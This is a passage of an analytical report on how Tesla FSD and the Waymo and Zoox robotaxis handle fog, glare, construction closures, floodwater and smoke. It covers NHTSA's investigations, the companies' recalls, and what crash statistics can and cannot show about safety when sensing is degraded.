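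The document could matter even though the alleged defect is not the lack of radar. American manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, so early test results could help establish whether Tesla should have acted sooner. For the same reason, NHTSA's request for any comparisons of performance in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change could prove valuable. The agency has also asked Tesla to explain "regressions", a term the company often uses as a performance metric in its internal documents about the detector.

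### The supervising driver and Tesla's public claims

Tesla generally holds that the driver must supervise FSD at all times. In its July 2024 release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024) reproduces, Tesla instructs drivers to "use additional caution and remain attentive" and states that FSD does not make the car autonomous. This correctly describes driver assistance, and a driver can usually see fog on the road without an alert.

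But a driver who notices the fog may not know that FSD has stopped detecting a car ahead that the driver can still see. Glare adds another problem, because the sun that saturates the camera may also be in the driver's eyes. The same glare could then cause both the system and the driver who is meant to take over to fail.

Tesla's public messaging can also affect how closely drivers supervise FSD. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and videos and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. Two are about poor visibility. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, a driver asked about texting while using FSD, and Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding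 traffic, yes".

The whiteout statement might be literally true, in the sense that FSD stays on and the car keeps moving. A driver deciding whether to trust FSD needs to know whether it can detect a stopped car in time to brake. If FSD detects hazards 20 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and can brake at 2 m/s² on snow, the sight-distance rule limits the car to 29 km/h. NHTSA has not found that any of the 15 statements misled a driver in the nine crashes, but it has asked Tesla what drivers understand about FSD's limits in poor visibility.

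### Tesla's reply and the position in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for more time on eight requests and received an extension to 23 September. Those requests cover the crash records, the "Radar Saves Us" material, photon counting, the history of design changes and the reduction of false alarms. The original deadline still applied to requests about the alarm thresholds, the warning times, the change to the alert and the public statements. A late or incomplete answer can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, which a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach.

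No public version of the answers had appeared by early December, though Tesla may have sent them. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its 2025 answers to NHTSA's questions about its robotaxi service, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked about the March upgrade for an article that Transport Topics carried.

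Tesla has meanwhile continued to change the software. Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024) lists "improved camera cleaning" in FSD version 13.2.1, from December 2024. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands the rollout of FSD v14.2.2.4 (2025.45.9)* reports that version 14.2.2.4 added an alert for residue on the inside of the windscreen, where the wipers can't reach. In the same version, poor camera visibility can make the system monitor the driver's attention more strictly. This is sensible because it prepares the driver before a hazard appears, but it only works if the system detects the poor visibility, and NHTSA suspects that this detection fails.

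Tesla released version 15 in November 2026. *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (纯电星球News, 2026) reproduces the company's announcement in Chinese. In it, Tesla promises more natural speed control in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations, but does not explain how it measured the improvement. "More natural" could mean that the car slows to suit its detection distance, or just that it brakes more smoothly. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, mentions an owner's account of using version 15 in fog and Musk's approval of it, but one owner's drive is very weak evidence about rare failures.

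The engineering analysis still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026. Electrek reports that this stage typically takes up to 18 months, so it could run until around September 2027. NHTSA has alleged a defect and published evidence for it, but has not concluded that the defect exists. It also has not shown that FSD crashes more often in fog than human drivers do, or that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

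The earlier investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas ended without a finding of serious hazard. An earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, ended after Tesla recalled every car that had it. When NHTSA closed that analysis, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

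A recall of FSD might not require new sensors. Because the alleged defect concerns detection and warning, Tesla could respond with software that warns drivers earlier, restores the chime or disengages in thick fog. NHTSA would then have to judge whether drivers get enough time to respond and whether false alarms lead them to ignore the warnings.

Better warnings would not protect passengers in a driverless Tesla. In May 2025, as part of the same investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla how its planned robotaxis would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) distinguishes rides that begin in poor visibility from rides that run into it on the way.

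## Robotaxi recalls over closure signs, floodwater and smoke

Unlike a Tesla running FSD, a robotaxi has no driver to catch its errors. In 2026, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox recalled their robotaxis over how the cars had behaved around freeway closures, floodwater and smoke.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a safety defect exists. The standard form's space for the cause of the defect is blank in all three filings. But the descriptions and chronologies are detailed enough to judge, for most of the events, whether the car misperceived the road, failed to detect its mistake or chose the wrong action.

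### Past the signs and between the cones

On 11 April 2026, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. These were planned closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on the cars' maps beforehand. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

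On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. US federal guidance allows the gap between cones along a closed lane, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway, that is 130 feet (40 metres), or about eight car lengths. Software that treated each cone as a separate object to avoid would have plenty of room to drive between them.

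Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both. These causes can be hard to separate. In an invented example, a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to staying behind a braking lorry, 3 to moving into the next lane if it is closed, and 0 if it is open. If the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for moving is 2.7, and the car stays in its lane. If it estimates only a 30 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 0.9, and the car moves even if the lane is in fact closed. Weak recognition can therefore look like a bad choice of priorities. Better recognition or a higher penalty for entering a closed lane would correct the error, and Waymo's remedy includes both kinds of change.

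The Phoenix events were mainly failures of perception, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. In some of the Bay Area events, the car may have perceived the closure and acted wrongly. The defect also includes driving "at speed" inside the zone, so the cars were also poor at detecting their mistake. A car in a closed lane has plenty of evidence that something is wrong, such as parked machinery and workers in reflective clothing.

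Waymo suspended freeway driving again after the May events. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and to give remote assistants a larger role when a car enters a construction zone.

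The slowdown is especially valuable because it can work after the car has missed the signs. With half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 99 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 18 metres from 25 mph. The slowdown still depends on the software detecting a possible construction zone.

### The closed lanes in autumn

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later filing lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto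 the shoulder.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV noted that the new incidents had happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It told the Associated Press that the recent construction-zone events had caused no collisions or injuries.

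Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company said the defect arises in "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

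It is unclear whether the autumn events had the same cause as those in spring. The June software may have corrected one way of misreading a closure and left others. But the description of the new defect closely matches that of the old one, and the June remedy was meant to prevent entry into construction zones generally.

The dates also show how hard it is to verify that a remedy works. The incidents in the new filing begin on 1 October, three months after the last car received the June software. If there were none over the summer, anyone who checked in September would have concluded that the remedy worked. But construction sites differ in their signs, cones and lane layouts, so a summer without incidents is evidence only about the sites the cars encountered in that time.

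Waymo suspended freeway driving on its own initiative in May and resumed it before the end of June. California's restriction will last until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its corrective actions work, but the DMV will face the same difficulty in deciding how many uneventful miles are enough.

### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

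The software had detected the water and classified it as a possible danger, so the failure was in how it responded. Slowing down helps in fog, but it does not reduce the main danger at a flood, which is the depth of the water.

A car can float in roughly half a metre of water. Suppose it weighs 2.2 tonnes, its underside measures 7.5 square metres and sits 17 centimetres above the road, and no water leaks in. Each centimetre of water above the underside then supports 75 kilograms. At a depth of 32 centimetres, the water supports about half the car's weight, so the tyres lose about half their grip. The car floats at 46 centimetres, but a current can sweep it away in shallower water.

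Sensors are poor at measuring this depth. A camera 2 metres above the road views water 40 metres ahead at an angle of about 3 degrees, where the surface mostly reflects the sky. Still water can also reflect lidar pulses away from the car. A detailed map could help, because still water has a level surface. If the car locates the edge of the water and the map shows that the road dips half a metre below that point, the water is about half a metre deep. A car that can't estimate the depth should not drive into water that might be impassable.

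Waymo's filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which implies that its cars handled floods better on slower roads. One possible reason is that the developers made the software less likely to stop in fast lanes, where a stopped car could be hit from behind.

Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on the day of the incident, tightening its weather controls and changing the maps to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. It also paused service in San Antonio while it reviewed its flood procedures, according to Electrek. Transport Topics reports that the company was working on "additional software safeguards". NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim remedy and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final one. No final remedy appears to have become public by early December, more than seven months after the incident.

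The interim measure works only as well as the operator can predict floods. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when no weather-based control would apply. On 18 November, a storm in San Francisco disrupted some Waymo cars even though the company had tracked it in advance. Water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record lists another that was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

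Unlike the San Antonio car, the Oak Street car stopped before the water. It then had no good way to continue, although other vehicles could still pass. Stopping was the safer of the two mistakes, but a complete remedy also has to get the car out of the way.

### A fire scene behind smoke

Zoox's recall is the clearest case of degraded sensing. On 20 June, one of its empty robotaxis encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed. Emergency crews had not put out cones before the car arrived, but later used cones to block two of the three through lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

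NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Perception failed because smoke hid the scene, and the software did not detect soon enough that smoke had reduced how far the car could see. Zoox says the remedy "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, so the car already had some smoke detection, but it did not work well enough.

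The hard braking shows that the car eventually detected something it had to avoid. If it had recognised the smoke earlier, it could have slowed before it needed to brake hard. With 10 metres of visibility, the sight-distance rule allows about 28 km/h on a dry road, assuming half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s². Stopping outside the smoke and asking for remote assistance would have been better still. Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel, so a firefighter can't get in and drive one out of the way.

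After its safety committee met on 7 July, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires as an interim measure. It released new software to all 105 vehicles on 15 July and filed the recall the next day. After reviewing similar events, the company said the incident was the only one of its kind.

That is little evidence. The affected software was in use for 83 days, or about 8,700 vehicle-days if all 105 cars drove every day. One event in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate nearly five times as high. At the observed rate, a fleet of 3,800 cars would have such an encounter every two or three days. A small fleet encounters fewer hazards, but its operator also takes much longer to discover them.

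### NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes

On 8 July, the day after Zoox's committee met, NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems about driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking crews and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" Morrison wrote, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026).

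Morrison called the inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for both performance insufficiencies and gaps in the specification. A developer therefore could not answer the letter by showing that its cameras and computers had no faults.

The Next Web cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of Waymos. In June, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the way to a natural gas explosion at an apartment building. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in late May. A rate can't be calculated from these reports because nobody has published how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble. In several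 of the incidents, the car was in the way, which can happen even with perfect sensing.

NHTSA asked developers for solutions by the end of July. KJZZ (2026) reports that the letter named no penalties, but the agency said it would keep using its enforcement authority against developers that failed to act. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would turn the request into legal duties with deadlines and civil penalties, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

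Waymo's other November recall covered cars that could fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals at a junction. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the recall. An officer's raised hand is harder to interpret than a cone or a red light, because its meaning depends on who is signalling and to whom.

### Comparing the recalls

The table compares the three cases with the earlier school-bus recall. Each delay runs from the first event known from the filings to the date the whole fleet had new software.

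| Recall | What the car did | What failed | Days to software fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (Waymo, 25E084) | Stopped, then drove past the bus | Action | 56 | Most known incidents came after the fix |
| Freeway closures (Waymo, 26E035) | Passed signs or cones and drove on at speed | Perception, detection of the mistake, and in some cases action | 79 | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
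| Floodwater (Waymo, 26E026) | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Action | No final fix published | Cars got stuck on flooded streets in November |
| Smoke (Zoox, 26E044) | Entered a hidden fire scene, then braked hard | Perception and degradation detection | 25 | No repeat known |

As with the school buses, better sensors would probably not have prevented the flood event, because the car had already detected enough to justify stopping. In both cases, the software moved the car when the situation was doubtful. Tests that measure only detection range would not reveal this weakness. A test of the flood case would need to present water of unknown depth and check whether the car stops.

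Only the Zoox recall clearly involved conditions that obscured the sensors' view. Waymo's filing does not mention bad weather or dirty lenses at the closures, so the signs and cones may have been fully visible. Closures still matter for degraded sensing because fog or glare would make the same signs harder to recognise.

### Does the fleet learn, or does the public do the testing?

On a favourable reading, Waymo's handling of the recalls shows that monitoring finds defects early and the company corrects them across the whole fleet. Waymo says it "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and informed regulators before filing the June recall, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. One empty car's mistake in San Antonio led to restrictions on nearly 3,800 systems the same day, whereas human drivers don't automatically learn from another person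 who drives into a flood.

Conventional recalls are also much slower than robotaxi recalls. Owners have to receive a notice and, for many defects, bring the car to a workshop, and some never do. Waymo and Zoox own their cars and can update all of them within days or weeks. A recall notice may even come long after the correction. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems over software it had replaced in November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet is today, and a company that reports its defects readily may look worse than one that doesn't.

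The less favourable reading is that these companies are using public roads as their stress test. None of the hazards was unusual, since freeways close for roadworks, fires produce smoke, and San Antonio is in a part of Texas known for flash floods. A tester could put closure signs and cones on a test track, or add smoke to recorded sensor data, before any car carried passengers. If Waymo or Zoox ran such tests, the public filings don't describe them.

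Waymo was also slower to learn from the freeway closures. Its committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix event, and by then five more cars had driven past closure signs. In November, three cars entered closed lanes four days after the Burlingame incidents. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake when they meet the same layout, which may be why the events came in groups of five, seven and three. An operator can limit such repeats by blocking a stretch of road on every car's map as soon as one car goes wrong there, but only if it detects that first error within minutes.

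A larger fleet encounters a hazard more times during the same delay. If a fleet meets a hazard *λ* times a week and the company takes *T* weeks to respond, it should expect about *λT* encounters before the response takes effect. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 systems, and its November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. If encounters rise in proportion to the number of systems, the same delay now leads to 46 per cent more encounters. Waymo would have to cut its response time by about a third to keep the number constant.

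The lack of injuries is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents. Even if each incident had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of that result. The risk is probably much lower than 24 per cent, but it depends on where workers are standing, which Waymo does not control.

Both readings are partly right, as the flood recall shows. Waymo withdrew its cars from the hazard within a day but had published no permanent correction months later. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company also took its cars off freeways twice in one year for similar reasons. Withdrawal protects people quickly and is an advantage of a centrally managed fleet. But it doesn't show that the cars can now handle the hazard, and most of the evidence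 for learning in these cases shows only that the cars were withdrawn.

Repeated failures should also count more than first ones. Before 11 April, Waymo could have said it did not know its cars would miss ramp-closure signs. By October, construction closures were a known hazard with a published remedy. School-bus violations were also a known hazard when they recurred after Waymo's fix. Zoox has the best record of the four cases so far, but with 105 vehicles it has had few chances to fail again.

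NHTSA could test the two readings by asking for the evidence behind each remedy. For a closure recall, this would include the tests the old software had passed, the sign and cone layouts used to test the new software, and the number of closures the fleet handled correctly after the update. This evidence would show whether the old software had passed realistic closure tests that missed the problem, or whether Waymo had never run such tests and the software was first tested on public roads, among drivers and road workers.

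## What crash and incident statistics can show

Crash statistics cover far more driving than investigations of individual crashes do. The published figures show that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. No company publishes how far its vehicles drive with degraded sensing, so the figures can't show how well any system performs in that condition.

### The federal reporting order

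The main American source is a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators on its list (106 in May 2026), but not owners or drivers, to report certain crashes on public roads. A crash counts if the driving automation system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

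| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

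Crash report totals can't show whether driver assistance or automated driving is safer, because the reporting rules and fleet sizes differ. If a car scrapes a guard rail in fog without deploying an airbag or hurting anyone, a robotaxi operator has to report the crash, but the manufacturer of a driver-assistance car doesn't. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports and 5,400 automated driving reports a year, although millions of cars have driver assistance and robotaxi fleets number only in the thousands.

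Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and records their trips in detail, while a carmaker may never learn of a crash in a private car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators called.

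Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that can receive data from their cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA replies in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that its rule already covers information from any source. That only partly answers the complaint, because a company that doesn't look for crashes will receive less information.

The 30-second window creates another gap. If a driver takes over when fog impairs the system and loses control 40 seconds later, the order doesn't cover the crash, even though drivers in Merat and colleagues' study took about that long to steady their steering. NHTSA considers 30 seconds appropriate but will reconsider it when it makes the order a permanent regulation.

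### What the reports leave out

Until the 2025 revision, the reporting form had a weather field with a single option for fog and smoke, and a lighting field that separated daylight, dawn or dusk, and darkness. Neither field had an option for glare or a dirty lens, so a company had to describe these in the written narrative.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a crash report's narrative, the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain confidential. These are the three most useful fields for studying degraded sensing. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85 per cent of all driver-assistance reports and redacts 99.9 per cent of its narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's large share of reports may partly reflect how many miles its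 customers drive with the systems on.

Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news stories by time, city and vehicle. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further matches from the investigation. This method can identify a crash but not what the car's cameras detected.

The reports don't include mileage either. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage, near misses or more detailed operating-domain data, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still request mileage in an investigation, as it has from Tesla.

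### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, based on police reports and weighted toward the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways.

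| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to allow for chance in counts of rare events. They treat the human rate as known, so they leave out any error in that benchmark, which could be larger than the error from chance. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

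Waymo's own staff produce these figures. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo researchers, including Kusano and Scanlon, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer human-driven cars.

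The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent). The judgements were subjective, and Waymo itself supplied the mileage data.

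Waymo crashes less than human drivers in both analyses, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which human drivers the analyst chooses for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Their figure covers the wider urban area and is not adjusted for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about 76 per cent lower than the human rate in their analysis and 90 per cent lower in Waymo's.

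### Criticisms and replies

Teoh and colleagues note that the average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet with a lower rate is not necessarily safe. Waymo replies that it measures the change from how people actually drive, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in injury severity between ADS and human crashes. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the injury figures more comparable.

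Waymo also combines data from all its software releases, so the total would barely change if a new release handled fog badly. Waymo correctly says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, but the combined total can hide problems in the current release, which is the only one passengers ride with.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. We might expect a car that can't detect the road to run off it or hit a fixed object, so this is mildly encouraging. But a crash type's share can be small because other types are common, and the analysis doesn't separate crashes in fog from those in clear air.

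The federal reports need a lot of cleaning before analysis. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only records marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one incident from another company.

### Fog, glare and darkness in the data

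None of these comparisons isolates the effect of degraded sensing. Waymo says that its benchmark reflects local conditions but that it does not adjust separately for weather or time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Teoh and colleagues report the conditions in which crashes happened. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3 per cent) were on wet roads, compared with 5 per cent of human drivers' crashes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Darkness accounted for 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 27 per cent of the human ones. That might mean the cars drive worse at night, or that robotaxis do more of their driving then. The study counts dawn and dusk as light, which hides any effect of low sun.

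An older study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) hints at a higher risk at dawn and dusk. It compared 2,100 accidents involving ADS or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. As Jang summarises the results, the automated vehicles had fewer accidents in most matched situations but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. Low sun could be one reason, but dawn and dusk also bring fading light and changes in traffic, and the study combined supervised and driverless systems. The result is a reason to collect better data, but it doesn't measure the risk from glare.

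Crash data are hard to interpret because operators choose the conditions they drive in. An operator that suspends service in fog, as Waymo has done in storms, will have few miles and few crashes in fog. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in clear air and 12 in fog, and drive 2 per cent of their miles in fog. Their overall rate is 4.16. Suppose also that a robotaxi fleet has 2 crashes per million miles in clear air and 20 in fog, but drives only 0.1 per cent of its miles in fog. Its overall rate is 2.02, which is 51 per cent below the human rate, even though its crash rate in fog is two-thirds higher than that of human drivers.

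Over 271 million miles, only about five of this fleet's nearly 550 crashes would happen in fog. Even if it drove in as much fog as people do, its overall crash rate would be 43 per cent lower than theirs. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that the cars are safe when fog forms during a trip, although the operator deserves credit for the crashes it prevents by keeping them out of fog.

Cautious drivers may switch off driver assistance when fog appears, while those who trust it most leave it on. The crash rate in fog would then reflect drivers' choices as well as the quality of the cameras and warnings.

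### What nine crashes can establish

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility shows how little a count alone can establish. If crashes occur independently and the expected number is *μ*, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes as

P(*k*) = exp(−*μ*)·*μ*ᵏ/*k*!

For the nine crashes in that investigation, the exact 95 per cent interval for the expected number, *μ*, is 4.1 to 17.1. Nine or more crashes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time if *μ* were at the lower limit, and nine or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time if it were at the upper limit. The interval would be this wide even if NHTSA had counted every relevant crash.

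Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with FSD on in glare, fog or dust, which is not public. If it were 5 million, nine crashes would mean 1.8 per million miles, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.4. If it were 500 million, the rate would be a hundred times lower. The missing mileage could therefore add far more uncertainty than chance, which makes the expected number of crashes uncertain by a factor of about four.

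The interval doesn't account for under-reporting either. If NHTSA knew of only half the crashes, the real count would be 18, which is above the top of the interval. A larger sample with the same under-reporting would give a narrower interval but wouldn't correct the error.

### Failures and successes without a crash

Most sensing errors never enter crash data because they don't lead to a crash. A car may miss a stop sign when nobody is crossing, a pedestrian may jump clear, or a remote assistant may correct the car's mistake. Waymo's school-bus violations became public through media reports, citations and recall filings, not through crash statistics.

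Federal crash reports also leave out successful responses. A car that detects fog, slows down and parks safely generates no report, so nobody can compare the number of successes with the number of failures.

Crash data may capture only some of the effects of a stop in a traffic lane. If another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo and injures someone, the crash counts in Waymo's comparison. If two cars collide while trying to avoid the Waymo but never touch it, Waymo leaves the crash out because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. The federal order covers such a crash if someone alleges that the Waymo contributed and the damage is serious enough. Since 2025, however, operators no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle if the damage is below $1,000 and none of the more serious criteria apply.

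The operator also writes the narrative and may omit important facts. In Jang's data, nearly 18 per cent of crashes with an airbag deployment had narratives that didn't mention the deployment, although another field on the form recorded it. A narrative could omit fog or a blocked camera just as easily.

### California's broader reporting

California collects some data that the federal order does not require. Since 2014, companies testing automated vehicles there have had to report every crash that causes injury or any property damage. They have also filed annual reports of their test mileage and disengagements, which are times when the system failed or the safety driver took over. A disengagement can reveal a sensing failure that the driver caught before it caused a crash, but companies have differed in what they count as one.

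These mileage reports cover testing but not all commercial service. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used California figures totalling 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024, with a monthly peak of 1.05 million. Waymo's driverless cars alone averaged more than 1.1 million miles a month in San Francisco in 2024, so the figures must leave out many miles. The paper also cautions that its incidents come from several jurisdictions while its mileage comes only from California.

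A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Police can now officially record some missed signs that don't lead to a collision, but only if an officer sees them happen. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed in 2025 to collect reports of stranded vehicles and hard braking. These reports would capture some bad responses to degraded sensing, but they would need to include details of the conditions to distinguish problems caused by fog from ordinary breakdowns.

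### The figures that would allow a judgement

Teoh and colleagues ask for mandatory mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. For degraded sensing, regulators would also need:

- miles driven at different levels of visibility, including miles with a blocked or dazzled sensor
- from every company, the detection counts and warning times that NHTSA has requested from Tesla
- for driverless cars, where they stopped, for how long, and how often a remote assistant intervened
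- when and where the operator suspended service because of the weather.

Visibility has to be measured independently of the car's own detector, for example with a roadside sensor or a later review of the recordings. Otherwise, any fog the detector missed would count as clear air.

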